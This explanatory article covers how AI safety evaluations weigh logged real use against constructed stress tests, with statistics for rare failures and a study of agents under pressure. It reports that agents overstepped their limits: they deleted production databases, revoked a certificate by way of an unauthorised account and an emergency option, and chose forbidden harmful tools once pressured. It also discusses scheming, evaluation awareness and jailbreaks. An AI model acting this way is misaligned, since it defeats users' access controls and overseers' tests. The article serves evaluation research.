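# Realistic tasks and synthetic stress tests in AI safety evaluation

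## What realistic tasks and constructed tests each measure

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system will behave acceptably in use. Developers run these tests before releasing a system, and governments and outside researchers run their own. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which write text in reply to text, and agents, which are language models that can use tools to run commands, edit files and send messages over many steps. A *natural benchmark* uses tasks taken from real use, or sampled to match it, under the conditions in which they occur. In a *synthetic stress test*, evaluators construct a task and deliberately vary its conditions to learn when the system stops behaving safely.

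Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing deployment, and the agent is denied access when it tries to open a file of production credentials. The agent is allowed to report the denial or finish the work without the file, but not to copy the file by another route, switch to a different account or loosen the permissions. "The agent does not proceed after an explicit denial of access" is a *safety property*, a claim about behaviour that can be true or false of a run (one complete attempt at a task). Such claims need careful wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has a judge mark whether each constraint was violated in a run, and tells the judge to exempt any operation that the user explicitly confirmed. The denial rule needs the same exemption, so that reading the file does not count as a violation if the programmer has granted access since the denial.

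Whether the property holds usually depends on the *context*, which is everything the system receives or can infer about its situation, including instructions, history, tools, the user, pressure and signs of being tested. A deployed system's *operating distribution* is the full set of contexts it meets and how often it meets each one, which ranges from daily to almost never. A *failure condition* is a feature or combination of features of the context under which the property stops holding or fails much more often. *Prevalence* is the share of real conversations, turns or sessions in which a given misbehaviour occurs.

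A test result has *relevance* to the degree that it bears on behaviour and harm in the operating distribution. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, proposes a crude conversion from test results to estimated exposure, which multiplies the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries in that category. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts in one benchmark and 95.1% of the hate and toxicity prompts. Weighted by how often each subject came up in a collection of real chatbot conversations, the estimated exposure was about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. The model's failure rate on the test was roughly twice as high for hate as for self-harm, but its estimated exposure was roughly six times as high. The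 conversion assumes that the model treats real requests as it treats the benchmark's prompts, which an evaluator would want to check.

### Capability and propensity

A *capability* is what a system can do, and a *propensity* is what it tends to do. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) use this distinction in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* to analyse the risk from scheming, their term for an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They express the probability of an unacceptable outcome as the product of three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that the outcome follows if it does. The same three factors apply to the coding agent, which may lack the skill to get round a denial, have the skill but stop anyway, or get round the denial without doing damage.

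For coding agents, the middle factor is often uncertain. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the risk as one of authorization, because an agent can complete the stated task and still cause damage through steps the user never authorized. Its examples include a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased a company's production database and a backup in 2026. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise measures what models would do if they had dangerous tools, rather than what they can do.

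Propensities also need a different mathematical model from capabilities. Standard test theory gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success, but either too little or too much of a propensity can cause failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one. Up to a scaling factor, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), which is high only when the propensity θ lies between the limits b₁ and b₂. The paper tested this model on traits such as risk aversion, not on obedience to access rules, but the model fits that case too. If θ is persistence, a coding agent with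 too little gives up at the first error message, and one with too much works around an access denial. An agent that did nothing would pass every denial test, so a useful evaluation also includes tasks in which the agent should carry on.

One success is enough to establish a capability. A propensity is a frequency, and it has no value until someone says in which contexts.

### Earlier work on language processing

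Researchers in language processing encountered the limits of ordinary test data before language-model agents came into use. Their numbers come from models that have long since been replaced.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the programs used a shortcut, answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The shortcut works when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but fails when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge". In a commonly used training set, 2,158 examples agreed with the shortcut and 261 contradicted it, so a test set with a similar mix could hardly expose a model that relied on it. The researchers therefore built a set called HANS by generating 30,000 sentence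 pairs from templates, half of them cases where this or a related shortcut fails. Four models that scored high on the ordinary test were mostly right less than 10% of the time on those cases, where guessing would give 50%. HANS identified a condition under which the models fail, but it did not measure how often people write such sentences.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this kind of diagnosis into a general procedure called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid of abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors, against three types of test. Simple cases with known answers check that the ability is present. Invariance tests change something that should not affect the output, such as a place name. Directional tests make a change that should shift the output in a known direction. A commercial program for classifying text as positive or negative failed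 76.4% of simple negation cases and changed its output in 20.8% of cases where only the location changed. Testers could write cases from scratch or alter existing data. Ribeiro and his co-authors wrote that the first approach gives clean examples of rare phenomena but takes effort and covers little, while alterations are harder to design but yield many cases at once.

### Four steps from real use to invention

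Safety evaluators face the same choice of material, which ranges from natural to synthetic tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. Many of the others fell in between, such as shopping tasks collected from real people and run on a mock website. For safety testing, it helps to divide this range into four steps.

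In *logged real use*, the most natural kind of evidence, the evaluator controls only the selection and the scoring. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects coding-agent sessions from hundreds of real users, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines its 5,785 sessions with 14,789 others that developers had left in public repositories, for a total of 20,574. Such logs capture real users, real consequences and, if the sample is good, how often behaviors occur in real use. However, the evaluator cannot rerun a session with one thing changed, and sees only people who share their logs. What the evaluator can detect also depends on the kind of record. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compares the written instructions in 268 repositories with 6,541 commits (saved changes to the code) that agents made there. A check on commits can catch a forbidden edit, but would miss an agent that read a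 forbidden file and left no trace in the code.

With *replayed real contexts*, the evaluator takes a recorded conversation up to some point and has a different model write the next response. The method works on unreleased models, and the evaluator can repeat one context as often as the budget allows. The rest of the recorded conversation no longer applies, because the user was answering the old model. Any tools the new model calls must be simulated or left out.

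A *constructed scenario seeded with real material* takes a real repository, task or policy document and adds the condition the evaluator wants to study. *Permission Denied* (2026) comes close to this. It runs coding agents on tasks from an existing benchmark under increasingly strict access policies, the strictest derived from US government (NIST) standards. This design lets the evaluator vary which access is denied while keeping some of the clutter of real work. But the evaluator also chooses how often the condition occurs, so its frequency in the test is not evidence of how often it occurs in real use, and the added part may not fit the rest of the material.

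In a *wholly invented scenario*, a person or a model writes everything. The evaluator has full control and can create situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for, but gets no information about frequency and runs the greatest risk of leaving signs of a test. Models may notice these signs and show *evaluation awareness*, the recognition, stated or unstated, that they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

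### Two tests of the denial rule

A natural test of the coding agent would start from a random sample of real sessions. The evaluator finds the sessions that contain an explicit denial, reads what the agent did next, and reports how often denials occur and how often the agent proceeded anyway. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 denials in seven weeks of one research group's ordinary work with a coding agent. That is too few for a usable estimate of prevalence, but pooled logs from many groups could provide one.

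That estimate would not show what causes the violations. If they cluster in sessions with a deadline, those sessions may also have harder tasks, more impatient users and older code, and the log does not separate the effects of these factors. The log also cannot show what the agent would do in a combination of conditions that the sample does not contain.

The synthetic test uses one repository and one request and varies three things: whether the denial is present, whether the instructions mention an urgent deadline, and whether the safe route, such as a read-only copy of the settings that the agent is allowed to use, works or returns an error. Combining these gives eight versions, and the evaluator runs each many times. The agent cannot violate the property in the four versions without a denial, but they provide a baseline. If the agent rarely opens the credentials file even when nothing forbids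 it, rarely opening it after a denial is not evidence that the agent is obeying the denial.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which has a related design, places rules that block the user's goal either in the work environment, where the agent can find them, or in the user's instruction. It runs the agent with and without software that keeps prompting the agent to continue. In one run, the user had told the model Muse Glimmer 30B not to revoke a security certificate without a named approver's consent. The model ran the approval command from an account outside the approval group and, after the fourth prompt to continue, revoked the certificate through an emergency option.

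The eight versions would show whether a deadline and a broken safe route, separately or together, make the agent proceed. They would not establish how often real users create that combination, how much harm follows when they do, or whether some untested fourth condition matters more. They also would not establish whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing suggests a test.

### Internal, external and construct validity

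*Internal validity* is the degree of confidence that an observed difference comes from the factor under study and not from something that varied along with it. The synthetic test can have high internal validity because the evaluator sets the deadline and holds the rest constant, but mistakes are easy. The deadline message may make the instructions longer, or the developer may update the model halfway through, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists among the threats specific to AI. Evaluators can guard against the update by assigning runs to versions of the test at random and interleaving them in time. This doesn't control for the longer prompt, which has to be compared with a neutral message of equal length. The natural test has little internal validity on any question of cause.

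*External validity* is the extent to which a finding generalises to other settings. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats *ecological validity*, or generalisation to naturalistic, real-world settings, as a subtype of it. Generalisation is where synthetic tests are weakest. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in models released up to mid-2025, considering narrow samples, unrealistic conditions and evaluation awareness, among other factors. None reached high external validity. They add that no responsible experiment may be able to earn a high rating for the most dangerous properties, since it would be irresponsible to let a system copy itself across the open internet to see whether it would. The format of a test can also rule out the behaviour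 being studied. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 68% of safety benchmarks used isolated single-turn exchanges, which cannot include a denial followed by a second attempt. Real logs have an advantage, but they are not guaranteed to generalise either. For example, sessions from public repositories may be a poor guide to a bank's private code.

*Construct validity* concerns whether a test measures the property it is named after. An agent that mistakes a bare error code for a network fault and retries has failed to understand the denial, which is a failure of capability. An agent that runs out of time is counted as compliant even though it has not complied with anything. *Permission Denied* addresses part of this problem before interpreting its results. It replays each task's reference solution under the strictest policy, tries to write a compliant solution where the original no longer passes,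 and treats a task as blocked by design when the policy forbids an action the task requires. It then sorts failed runs into timeouts, early stops and wrong solutions. Natural tests need similar checks, because someone has to decide which logged events were denials and what counted as proceeding. *SWE-chat* uses language models to label its full dataset, and their errors carry over into any rate computed from the labels.

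### Why a single average is uninformative

Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed reported a pass-fail proportion as their main or only result. When behaviour depends on context, that figure reflects the mix of contexts in the test as much as the system. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues find this weakness in current measures of propensity generally. For example, a coding agent that acts unsafely only when it faces a deadline and the safe route is broken will look safe in a test where those conditions rarely coincide and dangerous in one where they often do, and both averages will be correct. Another agent that occasionally acts unsafely for no discernible reason could have the same average, but repairing the safe route would protect only the first agent's users. The software around the model is also part of the context. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark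 of boundary violations by coding agents, reports that the same models behave very differently under different agent frameworks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it also depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method.

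## The statistics of failure rates and failure conditions

When a system fails more often in some contexts than in others, its overall failure rate is a weighted sum over all the contexts in the operating distribution:

overall failure rate = Σ (frequency of the context × failure rate in that context)

A natural sample estimates the overall failure rate because contexts appear in it about as often as they do in use, while a stress test estimates failure rates only in the contexts the evaluator chose to build.

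### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and describe a coding agent that is sometimes denied access. A failure is any unauthorised use of credentials, so one can occur even in a session where the agent is not denied access.

| Context | Share of sessions | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary session, no denial | 98.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Denial, safe route works | 1% | 1% | 10 |
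| Denial, safe route fails | 0.1% | 30% | 30 |
| All sessions | 100% | 0.04% | 40 |

The combination of a denial and a failing safe route occurs in one session in a thousand and causes three quarters of the failures.

Suppose the evaluator can run only 2,000 sessions. If they choose the sessions at random, they should expect 0.8 failures and have a 45% chance of seeing none. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.0004 × 0.9996 / 2,000), or about 45 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate of 40 per 100,000.

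If they instead spend 1,000 runs on each of the two risky contexts, they should see about 10 failures after a denial alone and 300 in the combination. Multiplying each measured rate by the context's share of sessions and adding the results again gives about 40 per 100,000, but now the standard error is only about 3.5. A natural sample would need about 333,000 runs to be as precise. (An even split is not quite the best one. About 1,370 runs for the denial alone and 630 for the combination would bring the error down to 3.2, because the milder context is ten times as common and errors in its rate count for more.)

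The estimate is only this precise if the shares are right. If the combination occurs in 0.3% of sessions rather than 0.1%, the true rate is 100 per 100,000, but the calculation still gives about 40 with the same small standard error. Logs of real use can supply the shares, and counting contexts in old logs takes less work than running a new agent, but it requires many logs. Two thousand sessions would contain about two cases of the combination. A hundred thousand would contain about 100, give or take 10, which still adds an error of about 3 per 100,000 to the final estimate.

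The evaluator also assumed that ordinary sessions are safe and tested none of them. If the agent misused credentials in one ordinary session in 2,000, the overall rate would be about 89 per 100,000, and the stress test would miss more than half of those failures. Natural data is needed to check this assumption and to find out whether real denials produce the same behaviour as constructed ones. An agent that fails in 30% of invented cases might fail in 10% or 60% of real ones, and more runs of the invented cases would not reveal the difference.

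### What a clean record can show

Suppose an agent completes n randomly drawn sessions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the sessions are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

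After 2,000 sessions without a failure, the bound is 150 per 100,000, nearly four times the true rate in the example. The evaluator would need about 75,000 ordinary sessions without a failure to show that such sessions contribute at most 4 per 100,000, a tenth of the total. The rule also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles.

The same formula gives the chance of catching a rare failure before release. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million test conversations is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or a little under 10%. Over a billion conversations after release, the same failure would be expected about 100 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the use of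 deployed models at billions a day.

Evaluators who forecast prevalence from real conversations face the same limit. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 conversations with no such misbehaviour. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI also uses AI agents that actively search for misbehaviour, partly because some failures are too rare to appear in routine traffic.

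### The older debate about software

Software engineers argued over this choice long before language models existed. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared *operational testing*, in which testers draw inputs at random with the frequencies expected in use, with *debug testing*, in which testers look for failures where they suspect them. They define a program's failure probability by multiplying each possible input's probability in use by 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if it does not, then adding the results. This is the weighted sum above for a program that always treats the same input in the same way. A language model can answer the same prompt in several ways, so the weighted sum uses its probability of failing on that prompt instead of 0 or 1.

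Few industrial organisations used operational testing at the time. The Cleanroom method, which relied on formal methods and random testing of whole systems, generally left out debug testing, and the testing specialist Boris Beizer attacked it for creating false confidence. Frankl and her co-authors thought neither side had supported its case with evidence, and asked whether debug testing or operational testing leaves a program more reliable once testers have fixed the failures they found.

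Their simplest model has one set of failing inputs. Let u be the probability that an input in real use falls in this set, and d the probability that a debug test does. After T tests, and a fix if any test failed, the expected failure probability is u(1 − d)ᵀ with debug testing and u(1 − u)ᵀ with operational testing. Debug testing is better whenever d is larger than u. For the coding agent, the combination of a denial and a failing safe route causes a failure in 0.03% of natural runs. If half of the stress tests build that combination, 15% of all stress tests will fail. After 20 runs, the chance of missing the problem is about 4% with stress tests and over 99% with natural sampling.

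With several sets of failing inputs, the advantage can disappear. A tester might fix fifty failures that each occur once in a billion sessions. This would lower the overall rate by 0.005 failures per 100,000 sessions, while one unnoticed failure condition kept causing 30 per 100,000. Frankl and colleagues conclude that the method that is best at finding failures does not always deliver the best reliability. They count failures only by frequency, but acknowledge that the consequences can vary greatly. A rare failure that would erase a company's backups may deserve fixing before a common nuisance. To account for this, they propose running the analysis separately for each level of severity.

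The model also assumes that every tester responds to a failure with the same successful fix, which the paper describes as unrealistic for highly reliable programs. The assumption is probably even less realistic for language models, because developers usually fix a behaviour by further training, which can leave the failure in place in similar situations or change behaviour elsewhere.

Neither method is enough for very rare failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that standard statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing. A common target for flight-critical systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that claim by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected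 reliability growth models, which project future reliability from the record of failures and fixes, as a solution. Frankl and colleagues note that debug testing might achieve such reliability but could not demonstrate it.

Others reached similar conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was a little more hopeful. He showed that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he did not expect this to always be practical.

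The pessimism applies only partly to language models. A large chat service collects more runs in a few days than any test laboratory could, so modest claims about common kinds of conversation are testable. But those runs are evidence about one version of the model, and at least part of that evidence has to be collected again after each release.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* is a standard technique for estimating the failure rate in real use from a test that includes dangerous contexts more often than they occur. Let f(x) be the frequency of context x in use and g(x) its frequency in the test. The evaluator weights each failure by f(x)/g(x), adds up the weights and divides by the number of runs. A failure therefore counts for less if its context is more common in the test than in use.

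Each risky context makes up half of the 2,000 stress tests in the worked example, so a failure after a denial alone has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure in the combination has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The expected 10 and 300 failures give (10 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.002) / 2,000 = 0.0004, or 40 per 100,000. Without the weights, the evaluator would report 310 failures in 2,000 runs, or 15.5%, which is almost 400 times the true rate.

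The estimate is right on average only if the test includes every context in which failures occur. Adding a few ordinary sessions meets this condition but makes the estimate unstable. If 20 of the 2,000 runs are ordinary sessions, each has a weight of about 99, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate by almost 5,000 per 100,000, while no failures would add nothing. Importance sampling saves effort when the evaluator already has a good idea of where failures occur, but it can do worse than natural sampling when that idea is wrong.

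Researchers on self-driving cars developed the technique further. Crashes are so rare that simulating ordinary traffic produces mostly uneventful driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) had the surrounding cars drive normally most of the time and carry out adversarial manoeuvres, such as cutting in, at selected moments. They trained a neural network to choose those moments, using only data from situations relevant to safety. They then weighted the results by how likely the manoeuvres were in natural driving, so that the crash rate remained an estimate for ordinary roads. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

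Researchers can use recorded traffic to estimate how likely a driver is to cut in at a given moment, but nobody has a comparable model of how likely a particular 30-message conversation is. Work on language models therefore began with a much simpler problem, estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is one specific rare token. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which works from the model's internal activations, on this problem.

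An evaluator who selects real conversations from logs can avoid modelling how probable they are. In 2026 OpenAI introduced LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model, with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. OpenAI presents LASER as a more efficient way to evaluate safety. Whether an evaluator can also estimate a failure rate from a sample selected in this general way depends on knowing each conversation's chance of selection.

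Conversations that a classifier rates as low-risk can account for most of the uncertainty in the overall failure rate. Suppose a classifier places 1% of logged conversations in a high-risk group, and the evaluator finds 40 failures in 2,000 of these and none in 2,000 of the others. The high-risk group contributes an estimated 20 failures per 100,000 conversations overall (2% × 1%). By the rule of three, which gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/2,000 on the low-risk group's failure rate, that group could contribute up to about 150.

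### Interactions between conditions

A correctly weighted failure rate does not identify the feature of the context that makes the agent fail. For that, evaluators can use a *factorial design*, which covers every combination of the conditions under study, as the eight versions of the denial test do. Suppose the evaluator runs each version 250 times and finds these failure rates in the four that include a denial:

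| | No deadline | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe route works | 1% | 1% |
| Safe route fails | 5% | 55% |

The deadline adds 50 percentage points to the failure rate when the safe route fails, but makes no difference when the route works. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, because the effect of one condition depends on another. With 250 runs per combination, the standard error of the 50-point interaction is about 3.5 points. An evaluator who started from the harmless case and changed one condition at a time would find that the deadline adds nothing and the failing route adds 4 points. They would probably predict a failure rate of about 5% for both together.

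The table also shows that the 30% in the worked example is an average across sessions where the safe route fails, assuming half of them have a deadline. If more users began working under deadlines, the 30% would rise without any change in the agent.

Natural samples can hide an interaction like this. If the safe route fails only during service outages, which also put everyone under time pressure, the effects of the failing route and the time pressure are *confounded*, and no number of logs will separate them. Sample size is also a problem, because 2,000 natural sessions would contain only about two with both a denial and a failing route, with or without a deadline.

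Factorial designs quickly come to require many runs, because each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, and ten conditions produce 1,024. A fractional design runs only a chosen subset, but the evaluator can then no longer tell some interactions apart. No factorial design will reveal a condition that nobody thought to include, such as a hidden trigger that someone planted in training.

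### Estimating rare failures in language models

An evaluator who sees no failures can still learn from how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Most queries in a test set have tiny elicitation probabilities, but the values vary. They used the pattern among the highest values to predict what a larger set would contain.

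The researchers converted each query's elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and looked at the share of queries above each score. According to extreme value theory, the highest scores can follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. The researchers assumed the Gumbel pattern and give separate reasons for doing so. In this pattern, the logarithm of the share above each score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it, so a set of 1,000 queries can be used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

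The main test used generated queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models came from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which Anthropic has since replaced. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they give developers false confidence.

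The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To study propensities, Jones and his co-authors also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts (the instructions a developer writes for an application) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

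These forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as queries in the test. The method extends a result from a small number of queries to a large number, and none of the experiments tested it on a different mix of contexts. It also requires the elicitation probability of each query. For most of the misuse experiments, the researchers computed the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. An agent's violation can take many forms over many steps, so an evaluator would usually have to repeat the whole task many times to estimate this probability.

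Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, reduce the number of runs by using a less safe variant of the same model, in which the harmful behaviour is common. They blend the two models' next-token predictions in different proportions and extrapolate to the safer model. For the small model Qwen 3 4B, they report needing 30 times fewer runs than with plain sampling. A commenter on their post described how the method could fail. If the safer model's rare insults use the word "buffoon" and the unsafe variant prefers "numbskull", blending in more of the variant makes only "numbskull" more common. The extrapolation is then based on "numbskull" and underestimates how often the safer model insults people.

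In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly ran about 225 prompts based on a safety benchmark on GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight models. He first used a version of the usual procedure, with three responses per prompt, and found no failures for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. He then drew 20 to 100 responses per prompt, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. Some prompts that had looked safe now failed intermittently, and the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two.

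Broadwater also reports that the measured failure rate rises with the number of responses per prompt before it levels off, and concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. This seems to conflict with his statistical model, which treats the responses to a prompt as independent draws with a fixed probability of failure. Under that model, three responses give a noisier estimate of the failure rate than 100, but not a lower one on average. The share of prompts with at least one failure should rise, however. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of producing no failures in three responses and an 8% chance in 50.

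Repeating prompts cannot make up for having a small number of them. If a model always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, the standard error from 225 randomly chosen prompts is 2 percentage points, however often the evaluator repeats each one. Similarly, if a model gives 100 responses to each of 20 prompts without failing, and failures depend entirely on the prompt, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 15%, because the sample size is the 20 prompts, not the 2,000 responses.

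### Whether something can happen

Some experiments do not need a representative sample. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued this in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), pointing out that many artificial experiments test whether something can happen, not how often it does. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth figure rather than a wire one that gave milk. Wild monkeys never meet either figure, but the result still counted against the theory that infants become attached to their mothers because they are fed, since that theory predicted they would prefer the wire one.

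Mook's defence holds when the claim under test is about possibility or mechanism. If a developer claims that an agent never uses forbidden credentials after a denial, one valid counterexample refutes the claim, however contrived the situation. If the developer claims that a monitor would catch the violation, constructing a violation is a reasonable way to test that. The defence doesn't justify reading the 55% in the factorial example as a forecast, or ranking two models for everyday use by their failure rates in a situation that users almost never create. It also doesn't justify concluding that a failure is impossible because a test did not produce it. Bertolino and Strigini make this point about ordinary software in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, where they say that no testing short of exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults.

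The defence is weaker for language models because, given enough attempts, a model may produce almost any output. Jones and colleagues note that even jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) that seem not to work occasionally succeed under repeated sampling. Showing that a failure can happen is therefore not very informative unless the experiment also gives its rate under a stated condition and under a matched control, such as 55% with a deadline and 5% without. The condition doesn't have to be common in real use for this comparison to be informative, but the agent must have understood the denial and must have been responding to the deadline rather than to signs of a test.

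## Experiments that change one condition at a time

The simplest controlled stress test compares two versions of a task that differ in one condition, such as whether the coding agent faces an urgent deadline after a denial. Researchers have reported large effects from such tests, though their comparisons do not always isolate a single cause.

### Building a stress test

The evaluator starts with a hypothesis about which condition causes a failure. It has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "A message saying that the release is due in an hour raises the share of runs in which the agent reads the forbidden file." A vague hypothesis, such as "The agent behaves badly under pressure", fits almost any transcript. The evaluator should also decide beforehand what counts as a failure, because anyone who looks for bad behaviour in a long transcript will usually find some.

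Next, the evaluator builds a base scenario in which the agent can do the task, can understand the denial and has some reason to ignore it. The evaluator then changes only one factor, here the deadline. A control removes the temptation by keeping the repository and the forbidden file but changing the task so that it no longer needs the file. If the agent opens the file just as often in the control, it may be opening every file it finds, and the deadline is probably not the explanation.

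Finally, the evaluator runs each version many times and reports the difference in failure rates with an interval. If the model fails in 5 of 100 runs without a deadline and 55 of 100 with one, the difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. If it fails in only 10 of the runs with a deadline, the difference is 5 points, give or take 7, which is compatible with no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 10%, the evaluator would need about 435 runs of each version.

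These intervals cover only the chance variation between runs of one scenario. To support a claim about deadlines in general, researchers also need to test many repositories and many kinds of request.

### Pressure and tool names

*PropensityBench* uses this approach on a large scale. It has 979 scenarios, generated with language models, that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. Combining each scenario with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. In each task, the agent has a job to do and two simulated tools that could finish it, one safe and one harmful. The system prompt forbids the harmful tool by name and describes the damage it would cause.

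Every call to the safe tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the software behind the tool and not in its own request. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool. It has up to 12 turns without any pressure, then receives up to 12 increasingly severe messages, with up to 12 more turns after each. Depending on the task, the messages concern deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's existence, offers of power or weakening oversight. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems to executives and board members. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or the messages run out.

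A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it used the harmful tool at any point. The researchers also repeated the pressure test with a harmless name for the harmful tool. For example, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`, while the tool's function and the warning about it stayed the same. These are the scores for seven of the twelve models:

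| Model | No pressure, harmful name | Pressure, harmful name | Pressure, harmless name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

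On average, the pressure phase added 28 points and the harmless name another 17, but the models differed widely. The pressure phase added about 8 points for o3 and 74 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the name added about 30 for o3 and less than one for Gemini. The headline scores do not include a harmless name without pressure, so they cannot show whether the name has as large an effect in that case.

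The comparison between names is the better controlled of the two, because the agent gets the same number of turns and the same messages in both versions. But a new name can change the action being described as well as the tone. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025), a summary of the benchmark, gives the example of renaming "use_fake_data" to "use_synthetic_data". Faking data is misconduct, while using synthetic data is often ordinary practice. An openly harmful tool name may also reveal to the model that it is in a test.

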